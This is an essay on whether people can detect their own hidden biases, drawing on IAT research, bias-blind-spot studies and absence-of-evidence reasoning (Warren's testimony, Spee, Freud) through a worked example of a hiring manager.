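*Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* describes eight experiments of this kind with 6,794 participants. The researchers pushed people's implicit reactions to something new in one direction and their stated opinions of it in the other. On average, people's predictions of their scores followed their opinions, even though their implicit reactions had moved the opposite way. Predictions were moderately related to scores among people whose reaction and opinion still agreed (a standardised coefficient of 0.35, where 0 means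 no relationship), but the coefficient was 0.06 among those whose reaction and opinion conflicted.

This is a problem for anyone searching for a hidden association, because people mostly suspect themselves of associations that conflict with their opinions. If the manager rejects the idea that men with drawls let people down, she may infer from that opinion that she doesn't have the association. She would then find no association almost as often when she had one as when she didn't.

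However, an attitude that a researcher created a few minutes ago may not produce a noticeable feeling, whereas one built up over years of working beside somebody might. There is also a little evidence that people can feel their implicit reactions. Andreychik and Bayha (2025), in *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, showed 204 people an unfamiliar stimulus either 30 times or not at all, too briefly for them to see it consciously. Only those shown the stimulus predicted their implicit reaction to it accurately. They had no conscious memory of it from which to infer their reaction, so they may have felt the reaction itself. But this was a single experiment, presented as a conference poster, and it needs repeating. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) extends accurate prediction to other implicit measures and other ways of predicting.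 That makes it less likely that the original result was specific to the IAT, though people could be inferring their results on those measures too.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe what the participants did. Holroyd thinks they were aware of their associations only as people can be aware of their habits, by observing what they do. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that the participants predicted their behaviour, and people cannot observe what they have not yet done. This objection is weak because someone who is always late can predict from past observation that he will be late tomorrow.

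Which of them is right matters less to the manager than whether her method would work on the association she suspects. She can't guess her reaction to her former colleague from how most people react to him, because there is no common reaction. But she knows she dislikes him, and could reasonably infer that a voice like his would bother her. If she had forgotten him and kept only an aversion to the drawl, she would have to feel the aversion to detect it.

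### Why people are surprised by their scores

Many people are surprised by their scores, which is odd if people can predict them. Gödderz and Hahn (2022) investigated this in *Biases left unattended*. They first confirmed that the surprise was common. In a study of 180 people who took the Black–White test, those who received ordinary feedback rated their surprise at 4.27 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.64 for those who were told, regardless of their score, that they had no meaningful preference. People told they had a "slight" preference were about as surprised as people told theirs was "strong", so the harshness of the wording probably wasn't the cause.

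Gödderz and Hahn suspected that people could notice their reactions but rarely paid attention to them. In their third study, they divided 393 people into four groups. The first group read that the test measured spontaneous reactions, looked at the photographs it would use, paid attention to how they reacted, and predicted their scores. The second did the same but made no prediction. The third predicted their scores without the explanation or the photographs, and the fourth answered questions about consumer preferences.

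The two groups who had attended to their reactions were less surprised by their results, whether or not they had made a prediction. The group who only made a prediction were no less surprised than the group who did neither. This counts against the idea that people know about their biases all along and only pretend to be surprised, because such people would have had less reason to pretend after predicting a bias on a scale.

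Attending also made people's predictions better in one respect. Of those who had looked at the photographs and attended to their reactions, 80 per cent correctly predicted which group the test would show them to prefer, or that it would show no preference. Of those who predicted without doing so, 65 per cent did. (We can't read miss rates off these figures, because they also count people who predicted a preference that the test did not show.)

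Gödderz and Hahn pooled the four studies that tested whether attention reduced surprise, including one that found no effect, and estimated a small reduction of 0.23 standard deviations.

Some of the surprised people may also have been right about themselves. On his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues that IAT scores contain a great deal of measurement error, and that people who get an unexpected result should be told that error may explain it. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* describes a continuing dispute about whether the race test measures anything that questionnaires don't. If a test contradicts what the manager found by searching his or her own mind, the test is not necessarily correct.

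Still, these studies give a good reason to distinguish "I have never noticed anything" from "I looked and found nothing". People often say the first as if it meant the second. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 600 of the thousand managers associate a drawl with unreliability. If none of the managers has ever paid attention to her reactions to drawls, perhaps one in fifty of the 600 will have noticed the association anyway. The other 588 will say that they have never noticed anything, and so will the 400 who don't have the association. The probability that a manager who says this has the association is therefore still about 0.60.

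Suppose they all listen to recordings of people with drawls and notice how they react. Seven in ten of the 600 who have the association find it, and one in ten of the other 400 wrongly think they have it. Of the 540 who find nothing, 180 have the association, so the probability that someone who finds nothing has it falls to 0.33. It would fall much less if people nearly always miss associations that conflict with their opinions, as the experiments with newly created attitudes suggest.

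The manager's search of her own mind was somewhere between the two, because she was looking back on an interview, whereas Hahn's students paid attention to what they felt as they looked at faces.

### From an association to a judgement

A manager who has found an association in herself still doesn't know whether it influenced her. Bertram Gawronski, a leading researcher on implicit attitudes, argues that psychologists should not define bias by the attitudes or stereotypes they use to explain it, because the explanation would then be circular (Gawronski, 2022). In the manager's case, the bias would be treating the applicant differently because he drawled, and the association would be one possible explanation for it.

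Researchers have tested how well IAT scores predict the way people treat members of different groups, mostly in laboratories. A 2009 meta-analysis by Greenwald and colleagues suggested that the scores predicted behaviour better than questionnaires did on socially sensitive subjects. *Predicting ethnic and racial discrimination* (2013), a meta-analysis by critics of the test, found that the scores predicted discrimination poorly and no better than simple questionnaires. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) analysed many more studies and found that the relationship was small on average and varied widely between studies.

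Even a correlation would not show that the association caused the behaviour. People with strong associations may also differ from others in where they grew up or whom they know, and those differences might explain how they behave. A better test is to change people's associations and see whether their behaviour changes too.

Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, of attempts to change implicit associations. The studies covered addiction and anxiety as well as prejudice, and the procedures ranged from a few minutes of priming to several weeks of training. The researchers used network meta-analysis, which can compare many procedures even if no single study tested them all. The procedures changed people's scores on implicit measures, but often by less than 0.3 standard deviations, and had trivial effects on behaviour. If the associations were driving behaviour,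 the changes in scores should have accounted for changes in behaviour, but they did not.

WashU's *Change the bias, change the behavior?* explains that reducing implicit bias could help with anything from discrimination to losing weight if it changed behaviour, but that Calvin Lai, who led the work with Patrick Forscher, found no evidence that it does.

This is evidence that implicit associations affect behaviour less than many people assumed, but it doesn't show that they have no effect. Most of the studies used a single brief session and looked only for short-term changes. Suppose a change of one standard deviation in an association changed behaviour by 0.2 standard deviations. A procedure that shifted the association by 0.3 standard deviations would then change behaviour by only 0.06, which most studies would be far too small to detect. Pooling hundreds of studies helps, but not if many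 of the procedures changed the score without changing the association. For example, people can change their scores just by following an instruction to fake them.

These findings affect what the manager should have believed before she looked. Suppose first that the drawl swayed half of the 600 managers who associate it with unreliability, so the probability that it swayed any one manager is 0.3. Assume also that it swayed those who missed their association as often as those who noticed it. Of the 540 managers who attended to their reactions and found no association, 180 have one, and the drawl swayed 90 of them. Finding no association therefore lowers the probability of an influence from 0.3 to 0.17, while finding one raises it only to 0.46.

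If the drawl swayed only one in ten of the 600, the probability that it influenced a given manager would be 0.06 before she searched and about 0.03 after she searched and found nothing. Most of her confidence that the drawl had not affected her would then come from how rarely such associations sway people, and very little from her search. But she should be careful about taking a low figure from these meta-analyses, because they average over many kinds of behaviour and mostly concern attitudes to whole groups, while her worry is about one man she worked with and disliked.

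## What do people conclude when they look inward and find no bias?

The manager found no bias in herself and took that as a reason to stop worrying. People often miss influences on their judgement, but this would do less harm if they stayed suspicious after finding nothing. Whether they do depends on how much they trust introspection to reveal a bias.

Psychologists have mostly studied this through the bias blind spot, the name Emily Pronin and her colleagues gave in 2002 to people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others. As Pronin reports in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2006), students who read descriptions of various biases said they were less susceptible to each one than the average American. Travellers at an airport said they were less susceptible than the other people there. Doctors think gifts from drug companies sway their colleagues but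 not themselves. Any one of these people may be right, but they can't all be less biased than average.

### Least bias in the judgement just made

Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, suggested that people judge themselves unbiased because they look inward and find no bias. In their first study, 99 Cornell students considered predictions about six events, such as getting an attractive job offer before graduating, developing lung cancer and living past 80. One group predicted how likely each event was to happen to them, compared with other Cornell students. Each member of a second group saw the predictions of one student from the first. A third group imagined the predictions they themselves might make, and a fourth imagined those the average student might make. Everyone then read that such predictions can reflect both a wish to be accurate and a wish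 to believe that good things will happen, and marked on a line which had more influence.

Students saw the least bias in predictions they had just made, but were more willing to admit that their predictions in general might be biased.

The researchers also asked 18 other students what they expected the average student to predict, and measured how far each set of predictions differed from those expectations. The more unusual another student's predictions were, the more biased people thought them, with a correlation of 0.45. For people's own predictions the correlation was −0.01. Students apparently treated unusual predictions as a sign of bias only in others, though a student who thought herself far more likely than her classmates to own a home one day could have wondered why. But each correlation came from only about 25 students, and the difference between the two falls just short of significance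 by a standard test that Ehrlinger and colleagues do not report.

A second study, with 127 students, found a similar but smaller difference (0.39 against 0.09). These students rated how intelligent, ethical, realistic and likable they were compared with the average student, or considered such ratings, and again saw the least bias in ratings they had just made. They then reported, on scales from 1 to 9, how they had looked for bias. Those judging themselves averaged 5.38 for searching inside their own heads, while those judging someone else averaged 4.39 for trying to get inside that person's head. Those judging themselves relied less on general ideas about how people behave (4.60 against 5.74).

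Ehrlinger and colleagues think that people who look inward for bias assume it leaves a trace they could detect, such as "the tug of wishful thinking". A student who feels no tug when rating herself concludes that her ratings were fair. But many biases may leave no such trace. People tend to define a good quality by the parts of it they happen to have, so a student with a good memory may think of intelligence as largely a matter of memory. She can then rate herself highly without feeling any tug. She would also feel none if her rating were accurate, so its absence is almost no evidence that she is unbiased.

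Looking inward can even make people more confident that they were fair, because they remember trying to be. The manager might recall that she smiled at the applicant and gave him an extra minute to answer, and conclude that she judged him fairly despite her dislike. She may have done both of those things and still marked him down because she disliked him.

People do sometimes notice their own bias. Ehrlinger and colleagues mention a baseball umpire who remembers how hard it was to call his own child out, and the loser of a coin toss who proposes the best of three, knowing he would not have done so if he had won. In both cases the person feels a conflict between the result and what he wanted. The manager felt no such conflict, because the vague answers and the dislike both counted against the applicant.

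A person can also find the source of a bias and mistake it for a source of insight. In another of their studies, athletes imagined a student committee deciding whether to open the university team's weight room to players in casual campus leagues. Both team athletes and league players thought that belonging to their own group would help a committee member see the issue clearly, while belonging to the other would distort his view. The manager could make the same mistake if she remembered her former colleague and told herself that she knew that type of man from working with him.

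Admitting to bias in general while denying it in each particular case can also lead to a contradiction. Suppose the manager accepts that irrelevant likenesses sway 30 of every 100 of her judgements. She looks inward after each one, finds an influence in five, and concludes that the other 95 were unaffected. Even if she is right about all five, she has missed 25 influences, so the probability that a likeness swayed any given one of the 95 is 25 out of 95, or about 0.26. She can work this out without knowing which of the 95 were swayed.

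### Is trust in introspection the explanation?

The first study doesn't show that introspection produced the pattern. People also saw less bias in a particular student's predictions than in those the average student might make, although they had no access to either student's thoughts. Perhaps the actual predictions looked more sensible than the ones people had imagined.

Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested the explanation more directly in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007). According to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022), people in the study judged either their own susceptibility to biases or that of other Harvard students. Those judging themselves said they had relied more on looking for biased thoughts and motives than on how people generally behave, while those judging others said the opposite.

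According to Pronin, people still show the blind spot when they have detailed access to what others were thinking, which suggests that having more access to their own thoughts is not the whole reason for it. They also say that inner evidence is more valuable for detecting their own bias than for detecting someone else's. Pronin calls this overvaluing of one's own introspections the introspection illusion, and says people generally assume that if they were biased, they would know it.

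If that assumption causes the blind spot, removing it should remove the blind spot. Pronin reports that after people had learned how little introspection reveals about bias, they no longer rated themselves as less biased than others. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed what people believed about introspection. The result doesn't show whether these people go on to correct their judgements.

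Pronin thinks introspection is only one of the causes. People also like to think well of themselves. They tend to believe that they see things as they are, so they suspect anyone who disagrees of being biased. If a colleague had wanted to hire the applicant, the manager might have suspected him of bias before she suspected herself.

In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021), Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated two of the original 2002 experiments with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, after first registering their plans. The blind spot was large, about one standard deviation. In the biggest sample, Americans rated their own susceptibility to bias at an average of 4.69 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the average American's at 6.48.

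The original researchers had also asked about shortcomings that people can easily see in themselves, such as procrastination and fear of public speaking. They found no difference between people's ratings of themselves and of others, and took this as support for the introspective explanation. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that people rated themselves more favourably on these shortcomings too, by about a third of a standard deviation. This difference was smaller than the one for biases, as the introspective explanation predicts. But people must have some other reason to rate themselves favourably, since they do it even for faults they can see.

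They are also reluctant to revise such ratings. In the same sample, 621 people compared themselves with the average American on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and then read that most people rate themselves too favourably. Only 18 per cent accepted that an objective measure would be less favourable than their own ratings. Some of the others were presumably right, but the 621 as a group had rated themselves well above average.

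Mandel and colleagues tested several explanations for the blind spot in two experiments with 1,057 people, and found it for all 18 biases they asked about. One was that people who claim to be less biased really are. People who scored higher on a reasoning test did have slightly larger blind spots, but smaller biases did not explain this. The one exception was the halo effect, the bias in Nisbett and Wilson's study of the teacher's accent. People with a larger blind spot for it did show less of it, but this was one significant result among six and may be due to chance.

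The introspective explanation also did poorly. In the second experiment, 404 people used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate the same two strategies that Pronin and Kugler had asked about.

| Average reported use | Judging oneself | Judging others |
|---|---|---|
| Looking inside the person's head | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Considering how people generally behave | 4.67 | 4.80 |

People said they had relied more on general behaviour than on introspection when judging both themselves and others, though the preference was slightly weaker for themselves. Those who relied more on introspection for themselves than for others had slightly larger blind spots, but this accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in blind spot size.

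Mandel and colleagues favour a different explanation, based on how researchers word the question. Respondents typically read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people, and then rate how much the average respondent shows it. A sensible respondent repeats what she has just read. The statement implies much less about her in particular, so she has more freedom when she rates herself. If this is right, the blind spot may be largely a product of the questionnaire.

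They predicted that more people would place others above the middle of the scale than would place themselves there, and that ratings of others would vary less. Both predictions were correct. In the first experiment, 74 per cent of people placed others above the middle and 50 per cent placed themselves there. But people would rate others higher under any explanation of the blind spot. Ratings of others should also vary less because everyone was rating the same average respondent, while each self-rating was of a different person. A stronger test would be to vary the wording of the introduction and see whether the blind spot changed.

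A better argument against the introspective explanation comes from the original 2002 research, in which people rated a parent as no more biased than themselves on nearly every item. The explanation does not predict this, because nobody can introspect into a parent's mind. Ehrlinger and colleagues suggest that people can use their own experience as a stand-in for the experience of someone on their side. This may be true, but it makes the explanation much harder to refute. Affection for one's parents could also account for the result.

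The 1 per cent figure is weaker evidence against the introspective explanation than it appears. If all thousand managers gave equal weight to looking inward and finding no bias, this could explain why they all judged themselves unbiased, but not why some had a larger blind spot than others. The question also measured how much people had looked inward, but the explanation depends on how much weight they gave to finding nothing. And to answer it, people had to report how they had reached a judgement, which is the sort of report that Nisbett and Wilson found unreliable. That is a reason to distrust the reported strategies in all these studies, including those that support the introspective explanation.

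The teaching result is harder for Mandel and colleagues to explain, although they could reply that people were only repeating what the lesson had told them about themselves. Trust in introspection is probably one cause of the blind spot, but nobody has shown how much it contributes. The blind spot is also an imperfect measure of that trust, because it is the difference between how biased people rate themselves and how biased they rate others. People might rate their own bias accurately and only exaggerate everybody else's. The manager's conclusion that she is unbiased is mistaken only if she underestimates her own bias.

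### "If it were so, I would know"

The assumption that Pronin attributes to people is part of a common form of reasoning. In *Beliefs About Perception Shape Perceptual Inference*, Mazor, Moran and Press (2025) say that after checking Taylor Swift's Wikipedia page, they are confident that she has not announced her retirement. The cellist Natalia Gutman's page doesn't mention a retirement either, but they are much less sure about her, because editors update her page irregularly. Their conclusions differ because they have different beliefs about whether each page would have mentioned a retirement if there had been one.

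To conclude that something is absent because they don't sense or remember it, people need to believe that they would have sensed or remembered it if it were there. In *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, Mazor imagines a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. He smells nothing and suspects that the shop has none. Then he wonders whether his nose is working, so he sniffs a mandarin. He can smell it, and he becomes more confident that there are no durians because he has learned that he would have smelled one, even though he has learned nothing new about what the shop sells.

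Mazor argues that people can infer that something is absent only if they have a self-model, a simplified picture of how their own perception, memory and attention work. The shopper's self-model has to include how likely he is to miss a durian and how likely he is to imagine one, which correspond to the manager's miss rate and false-alarm rate. The linguist Benoît de Cornulier expressed this requirement in a definition of knowledge, one of several he gave, on which John knows whether something is true if he would know it if it were true, and also knows that he would. The manager may not meet this definition, either because she is bad at noticing such influences or because she is good at it but has no grounds for thinking so.

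Experiments on memory show that these beliefs affect what people conclude. Fritz Strack, Jens Förster and Lioba Werth (2005) led some participants to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and others to believe the opposite. Everyone then had to say whether each word in a test had appeared on an earlier list. Participants were more likely to say that a word had not been on the list if it was the kind they believed was easier to remember. They apparently reasoned that they would have remembered the word if they had seen it. The lesson about introspection may have worked similarly, by changing what people thought they would have noticed.

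People's self-models are often good enough. According to Mazor, people generally take longer to decide that a target is absent from a display when it would have been harder to find. But people also make mistakes. They immediately notice a reversed N among ordinary Ns, yet when there isn't one, they search slowly through the whole display before deciding that it is absent. They underestimate how easily they would have noticed it.

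People also differ in how they allow for poor conditions. Mazor and colleagues ran three experiments in which people decided whether a letter was present in flickering noise while black patches covered part of the display. More patches make a letter harder to see, so seeing none is weaker evidence that it is absent. But covering more of the display consistently affected different people's decisions about absence in opposite ways. The researchers attribute this to differences in how people use their beliefs about visibility, not in how well they see.

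These experiments used letters and words, so they can't show how accurately people judge their ability to notice their own motives. There is reason to expect those judgements to be less accurate. People who are told that they have missed a target take longer to decide that the next one is absent. But nobody tells the manager when she has missed an influence, so she may go on assuming a miss rate of 0.1 when the true figure is 0.8. She would then put the probability that the likeness had swayed her at 5 per cent, when it should have been 28 per cent.

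### What people expect to see in their own minds

Philosophers and psychologists have often said that ordinary people believe their minds are transparent, meaning that they can find whatever is there by looking. Kozuch and Nichols (2011) tested this claim in *Awareness of Unawareness* by asking people, mostly students at the University of Arizona. They found that whether people believe they can find something in their minds depends on what it is.

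In one experiment, 32 students read about people who were paying close attention to their own thoughts and feelings. In one case, John is deciding to go outside but does not know why. Students tended to agree that cases like this could really happen, with an average rating of 5.34 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was only 4.09 for cases like one in which John did not even know that he was deciding. So people accept that someone may not know the causes of what is in his mind, even when he is paying close attention.

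People nevertheless think they usually know the causes of their decisions. Another 99 students gave an average rating of 5.47 to the statement that, if they pay attention to their thought processes, they can usually see what leads them to make the decisions they do. A similar statement about what leads them to feel an urge averaged 4.69. The belief about decisions is close to "if it were so, I would know", and someone can hold it while admitting that people are sometimes unaware of their reasons, much as Ehrlinger's students admitted to bias in general.

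Kozuch and Nichols also described two of the classic experiments to students and asked whether the original participants would have known what was influencing them. Students expected people not to realize that memorizing "ocean-moon" had made them think of Tide (an average of 3.19 out of 7). But they expected people who took stronger shocks after a dummy pill to know that they had blamed the pill for their symptoms (5.23), although few of the original participants had said so. These averages exclude the half of the students who failed a test of whether they understood the experiment they read about.

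The difference may be that blaming the pill looks like reasoning, whereas getting from the ocean to Tide does not. To test this, Kozuch and Nichols told 98 people about players who gave away more money in a game when something was at the top of their computer screens. Some read that it was a webcam, which is a reason to be generous because somebody may be watching, and others that it was a drawing of an eye, which is not. People were more inclined to think that the players knew about the webcam's effect (3.91 on a scale from 1 to 6) than about the drawing's (2.71).

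The manager's confidence may therefore depend on how she frames the question. She will probably expect to see the answer if she asks what led her to decide against the applicant, but she may expect to see much less if she asks whether a face set off an old association. Either way, she is looking for the same influence and is equally likely to have missed it.

Kozuch and Nichols compare people's confidence about their decisions to their confidence about machines. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding highly, then lowered the rating after trying to explain in detail how the devices worked, but they did not do this for procedures such as baking biscuits. Rozenblit and Keil thought that seeing the parts of a device makes people feel that they know how it works. Similarly, someone looking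 back on a decision can pick out a few thoughts and intentions, and may feel that she has seen how they produced it. But while trying to explain a zip soon shows a person what she doesn't understand, the manager can use the vague answers to explain her decision without getting stuck, and nothing is likely to show her that she has left something out.

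## Can finding nothing be a sign that something is hidden?

The manager might distrust her clear conscience so much that she treats it as evidence of bias. Biased people tend to believe they are fair, so perhaps she should expect to find nothing if she is biased. Accusers have often reasoned this way about other people.

In February 1942, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general and later Chief Justice of the United States, testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had not committed any sabotage, Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought a group secretly working for the enemy was waiting to strike all at once, as Japan had at Pearl Harbor. The government later interned the Japanese Americans of the West Coast.

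Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit, described similar reasoning in *Cautio Criminalis* (1631), his book against the witch trials. If the accused woman had led a bad life, the judges took this as evidence of witchcraft. If she had led a good one, they said that witches like to appear virtuous. They took fear at her arrest as a sign of a troubled conscience, and calm as a witch's bold front.

Conservation of expected evidence implies that a good life and a bad life can't both make witchcraft more probable, so Spee's judges were inconsistent to count both against a woman. A judge could consistently believe that witches live better lives than other women, but he would then have to count a bad life as evidence of innocence.

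### The missing sabotage

In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky objects on similar grounds to Warren's testimony, which he takes from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Yudkowsky says that a fifth column might well delay its sabotage, but sabotage is still less likely if there is no fifth column. The lack of sabotage therefore made a fifth column less probable, though it did not prove that there was none.

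Several readers replied that Yudkowsky had overlooked the possibility that, without an organised group, angry individuals would commit small acts of sabotage on their own. An organised group would stop its members from doing this until it was ready, so a complete lack of sabotage might be more likely with such a group than without one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the three possibilities are equally probable to begin with.

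| | Probability before | Chance of no sabotage so far | Probability after no sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organised group | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| Scattered saboteurs only | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| No saboteurs | 0.33 | 1 | 0.48 |

The probability of an organised group rises from 0.33 to 0.43, as the readers said, but the probability of any saboteurs at all falls from 0.67 to 0.52. So the lack of sabotage can be a reason both to fear a large attack more and to think that the people under suspicion are loyal.

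The readers' reply also depends on how likely scattered sabotage is. With these chances, a lack of sabotage makes an organised group more probable only if, without such a group, the chance of scattered saboteurs would be more than one in eight. Someone who thought nearly all Japanese Americans were loyal would have to side with Yudkowsky.

Another reader pointed out that an unusually low crime rate in a neighbourhood can be a sign that the Mafia is strong there, since it may keep order and bribe the police to record few crimes. This inference is sensible because neighbourhoods without the Mafia normally have some crime.

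Other readers defended Warren by saying he may have had strong independent reasons to believe in a fifth column. If so, he could have stayed fairly confident after hearing that there had been no sabotage. Someone who is 0.9 confident in a belief and learns something twice as likely if the belief is false should still be 0.82 confident. But he would then be keeping his belief despite the evidence. If he counts his explanation of the missing sabotage as further support, he will become more certain with every month without sabotage, whether or not there is a fifth column.

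One reader wished somebody at the hearing had asked Warren what he would accept as evidence that there was no fifth column. To be consistent with the readers' defence of him, Warren should have answered that a few clumsy, uncoordinated acts of sabotage would reassure him. But the reader thought it very unlikely that Warren would have found such acts reassuring.

### When a clear conscience counts against someone

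The same condition applies to the manager. Finding nothing makes a hidden influence more probable only if managers swayed by the likeness find nothing more often than managers who weren't. That is, the miss rate m must be greater than 1 − f, where f is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose the likeness swayed 300 of the thousand managers, 95 per cent of these don't notice its influence, and 20 per cent of the other 700 wrongly think it swayed them. Then 285 swayed managers and 560 unswayed ones find nothing. The probability that a manager who finds nothing was swayed is 285 out of 845, or 0.34, slightly more than the 0.3 before she looked. Only 15 swayed managers report an influence, against 140 unswayed ones, so a manager who reports one has only a 0.10 probability of having been swayed.

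Anyone who counts the manager's clear conscience against her therefore has to accept that a confession would have counted in her favour, and few accusers would. A colleague who would have taken "yes, I think it was the likeness" as proof of the motive can't also treat "no" as evidence of it.

There is also a limit on how suspicious a common result can be. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an influence after an empty search is at most the prior divided by the overall chance of an empty search. In this example, 845 of the thousand managers find nothing. Even if they had included every swayed manager, the probability would have been only 0.3 divided by 0.845, or about 0.36. Likewise, if Warren had expected a quiet winter whether or not there was a fifth column, the quiet could not have been a strong reason to believe in one.

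In a mixed group, people who look for an influence on themselves can be less likely to report it when it is there than when it is not, even if this is true of no individual in the group. Suppose that half of the thousand managers are scrupulous people, who are rarely swayed but often accuse themselves, and half are complacent people, who are often swayed but hardly ever accuse themselves.

| | Swayed | Swayed, found nothing | Not swayed | Not swayed, found nothing | Probability of an influence after an empty search |
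|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 scrupulous managers | 50 | 25 | 450 | 270 | 0.08 |
| 500 complacent managers | 250 | 240 | 250 | 245 | 0.49 |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 265 | 700 | 515 | 0.34 |

When a manager finds nothing, the probability that something is hidden falls from 0.10 to 0.08 if she is scrupulous and from 0.50 to 0.49 if she is complacent. But someone who doesn't know which kind she is should raise his probability from 0.30 to 0.34 when she tells him she found nothing. Most people who accuse themselves are scrupulous, so her report makes it more likely that she is complacent.

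So a colleague who hardly knows the manager could be right to become a little more suspicious when she denies the influence, even though she is right to become a little less suspicious of herself. But the manager can't assume that she is one of the scrupulous people. If she has no idea whether she is, she is in the same position as her colleague.

### Freud and the patient who says no

In "Constructions in Analysis" (1937), Freud answers a charge much like Spee's. A critic had complained that psychoanalysts play "heads I win, tails you lose". An analyst offers the patient a construction, a conjecture about some forgotten part of the patient's early life. According to the critic, the analyst takes agreement as confirmation and disagreement as resistance, and so claims to be right either way.

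Freud had given his critics some grounds for this. In his 1905 case history of "Dora", he wrote that when a patient first hears a repressed thought put into words, her "no" shows only that she is repressing it, and how strongly. A more emphatic denial would then be stronger evidence of the repressed thought. To be consistent, an analyst who believed this would have to become somewhat less confident in his construction whenever a patient readily agreed with it.

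By 1937 Freud was more careful. He wrote that a patient's "yes" is ambiguous too, since agreeing can be a convenient way to avoid going further, and that it has no value unless something else confirms it. He thought a "no" usually expresses resistance but may also be legitimate, so an analyst can safely conclude from it only that the construction may be incomplete. He advised analysts to look instead at what happens afterwards, such as whether the patient comes up with new memories that fit and extend the construction. If the construction is wrong, he wrote, nothing in the patient changes.

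If a patient's "yes" and "no" are both nearly worthless as evidence, neither gives the analyst much support, which answers the charge of inconsistency. New memories can support a construction only because their absence would count against it. But Freud's remark that a "no" usually expresses resistance reflects his confidence in his constructions more than any fact about denials. If most of an analyst's constructions are correct, most of the denials he hears will be mistaken, even if patients are no more likely to deny a correct construction than a wrong one.

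In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that Freud's claims were testable, disagreeing with Karl Popper, who had said that no possible observation could refute psychoanalysis. Grünbaum's main objection to Freud's methods was that analysts influence the evidence. A patient who senses what the analyst expects may produce memories and associations that fit it, so this material can't confirm the analyst's theory in the way Freud wanted.

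Suppose suitable new memories follow six in ten correct constructions and two in ten wrong ones. A new memory then triples the odds that the construction is correct. But if suggestion raises the rate for wrong constructions to five in ten, a new memory multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Freud thought people had greatly exaggerated the danger of suggestion and said he had never abused it in his practice. He could hardly have known this from memory, since an analyst can influence a patient without meaning to.

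Freud's paper "Negation" (1925) contains a better argument for treating a denial as a sign of what it denies. A patient describes a dream and says, "You ask who this person in the dream can be. It's *not* my mother." Freud concludes that the person is the patient's mother. The analyst had not mentioned her, and the patient would be less likely to rule her out if she had never crossed his mind. So the remark is evidence that he thought of her, but much weaker evidence that she is the person in the dream.

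Nobody suggested the likeness to the manager either. If managers who were swayed by a likeness are more likely to think of it, the fact that it occurred to her may be some evidence that it swayed her. But she should include this in her prior before she looks for a connection. It doesn't make her failure to find a connection a further sign that she was swayed.

### Closed-minded people looking for closed-mindedness

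Some traits make people worse at noticing that they have them. In *Vices of the Mind* (2019), the philosopher Quassim Cassam describes "stealthy vices", faults of thinking that are hard for the people who have them to detect. Closed-mindedness is an example. To discover that she is closed-minded, a person has to take seriously evidence that she is wrong about herself, which closed-minded people are bad at doing. Shy people have no comparable difficulty discovering that they are shy.

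Cassam's point doesn't imply that anyone who is sure of her own open-mindedness is probably closed-minded. Suppose that closed-minded people always fail to see their fault and that open-minded people never accuse themselves of it. Then everybody who looks finds nothing, so finding nothing isn't evidence either way. A trait that prevents its own detection can raise the miss rate to 1 at most. Denying the trait is evidence of having it only if some people without the trait believe they have it.

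Closed-minded people are quite plausibly less likely than open-minded people to say that they are closed-minded, since open-minded people should be willing to consider the idea, and some will accept it too readily. Suppose three in ten people are closed-minded, and 5 per cent of closed-minded people and 20 per cent of open-minded people say that they are. The probabilities are then the same as for the managers. A person who finds no closed-mindedness in herself has a 0.34 probability of being closed-minded, while a person who thinks she has found it has only a 0.10 probability.

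Given the second figure, a woman who sincerely concludes that she is closed-minded should apparently take this as evidence that she isn't. If she then drops her suspicion, she ends up with the same opinion of herself as the people who found nothing. This isn't a contradiction, because the figures describe people's first honest verdicts, before they have considered what those verdicts would show. The figures would also stop being accurate if people began admitting to closed-mindedness in order to look open-minded.

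The manager's suspected influence is different because disliking a former colleague doesn't make her worse at examining herself in general, although she may be reluctant to think about this dislike. If she is also closed-minded, that would affect all her inward searches equally.

### Are people who deny bias more biased?

Psychologists have tested whether people who find no bias in themselves are more biased, mostly by comparing people's performance on tests of bias with the size of their bias blind spot. If denial were a sign of bias, people with larger blind spots should do worse on these tests.

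Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) examined six cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects people's estimates. They found no sign that people with smaller blind spots were less biased. The size of someone's blind spot about a particular bias mostly didn't predict how much of that bias they showed, either.

In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire in which people read descriptions of 14 biases and say how much they and the average American show each one. They gave it to 100 people along with six sets of decision-making tasks, which tested, for example, whether the wording of a problem changed people's answers and whether people stuck with a plan because they had already spent money on it. Blind-spot scores were not related to performance on any of the six sets, with an average correlation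 of 0.08.

This result is also a failure to find something. A sample of 100 would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time, so the result rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

One of their other tests gave the accusers some support. It used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and among the 101 people who took it, those with larger blind spots tended to do slightly worse (a correlation of −0.23). But in both of their experiments, Mandel and colleagues found that people with larger blind spots tended to do slightly better on a different reasoning test (a correlation of 0.20). Moreover, these tests measure how well people reason, while someone who denies that a likeness swayed her is making a much more specific claim.

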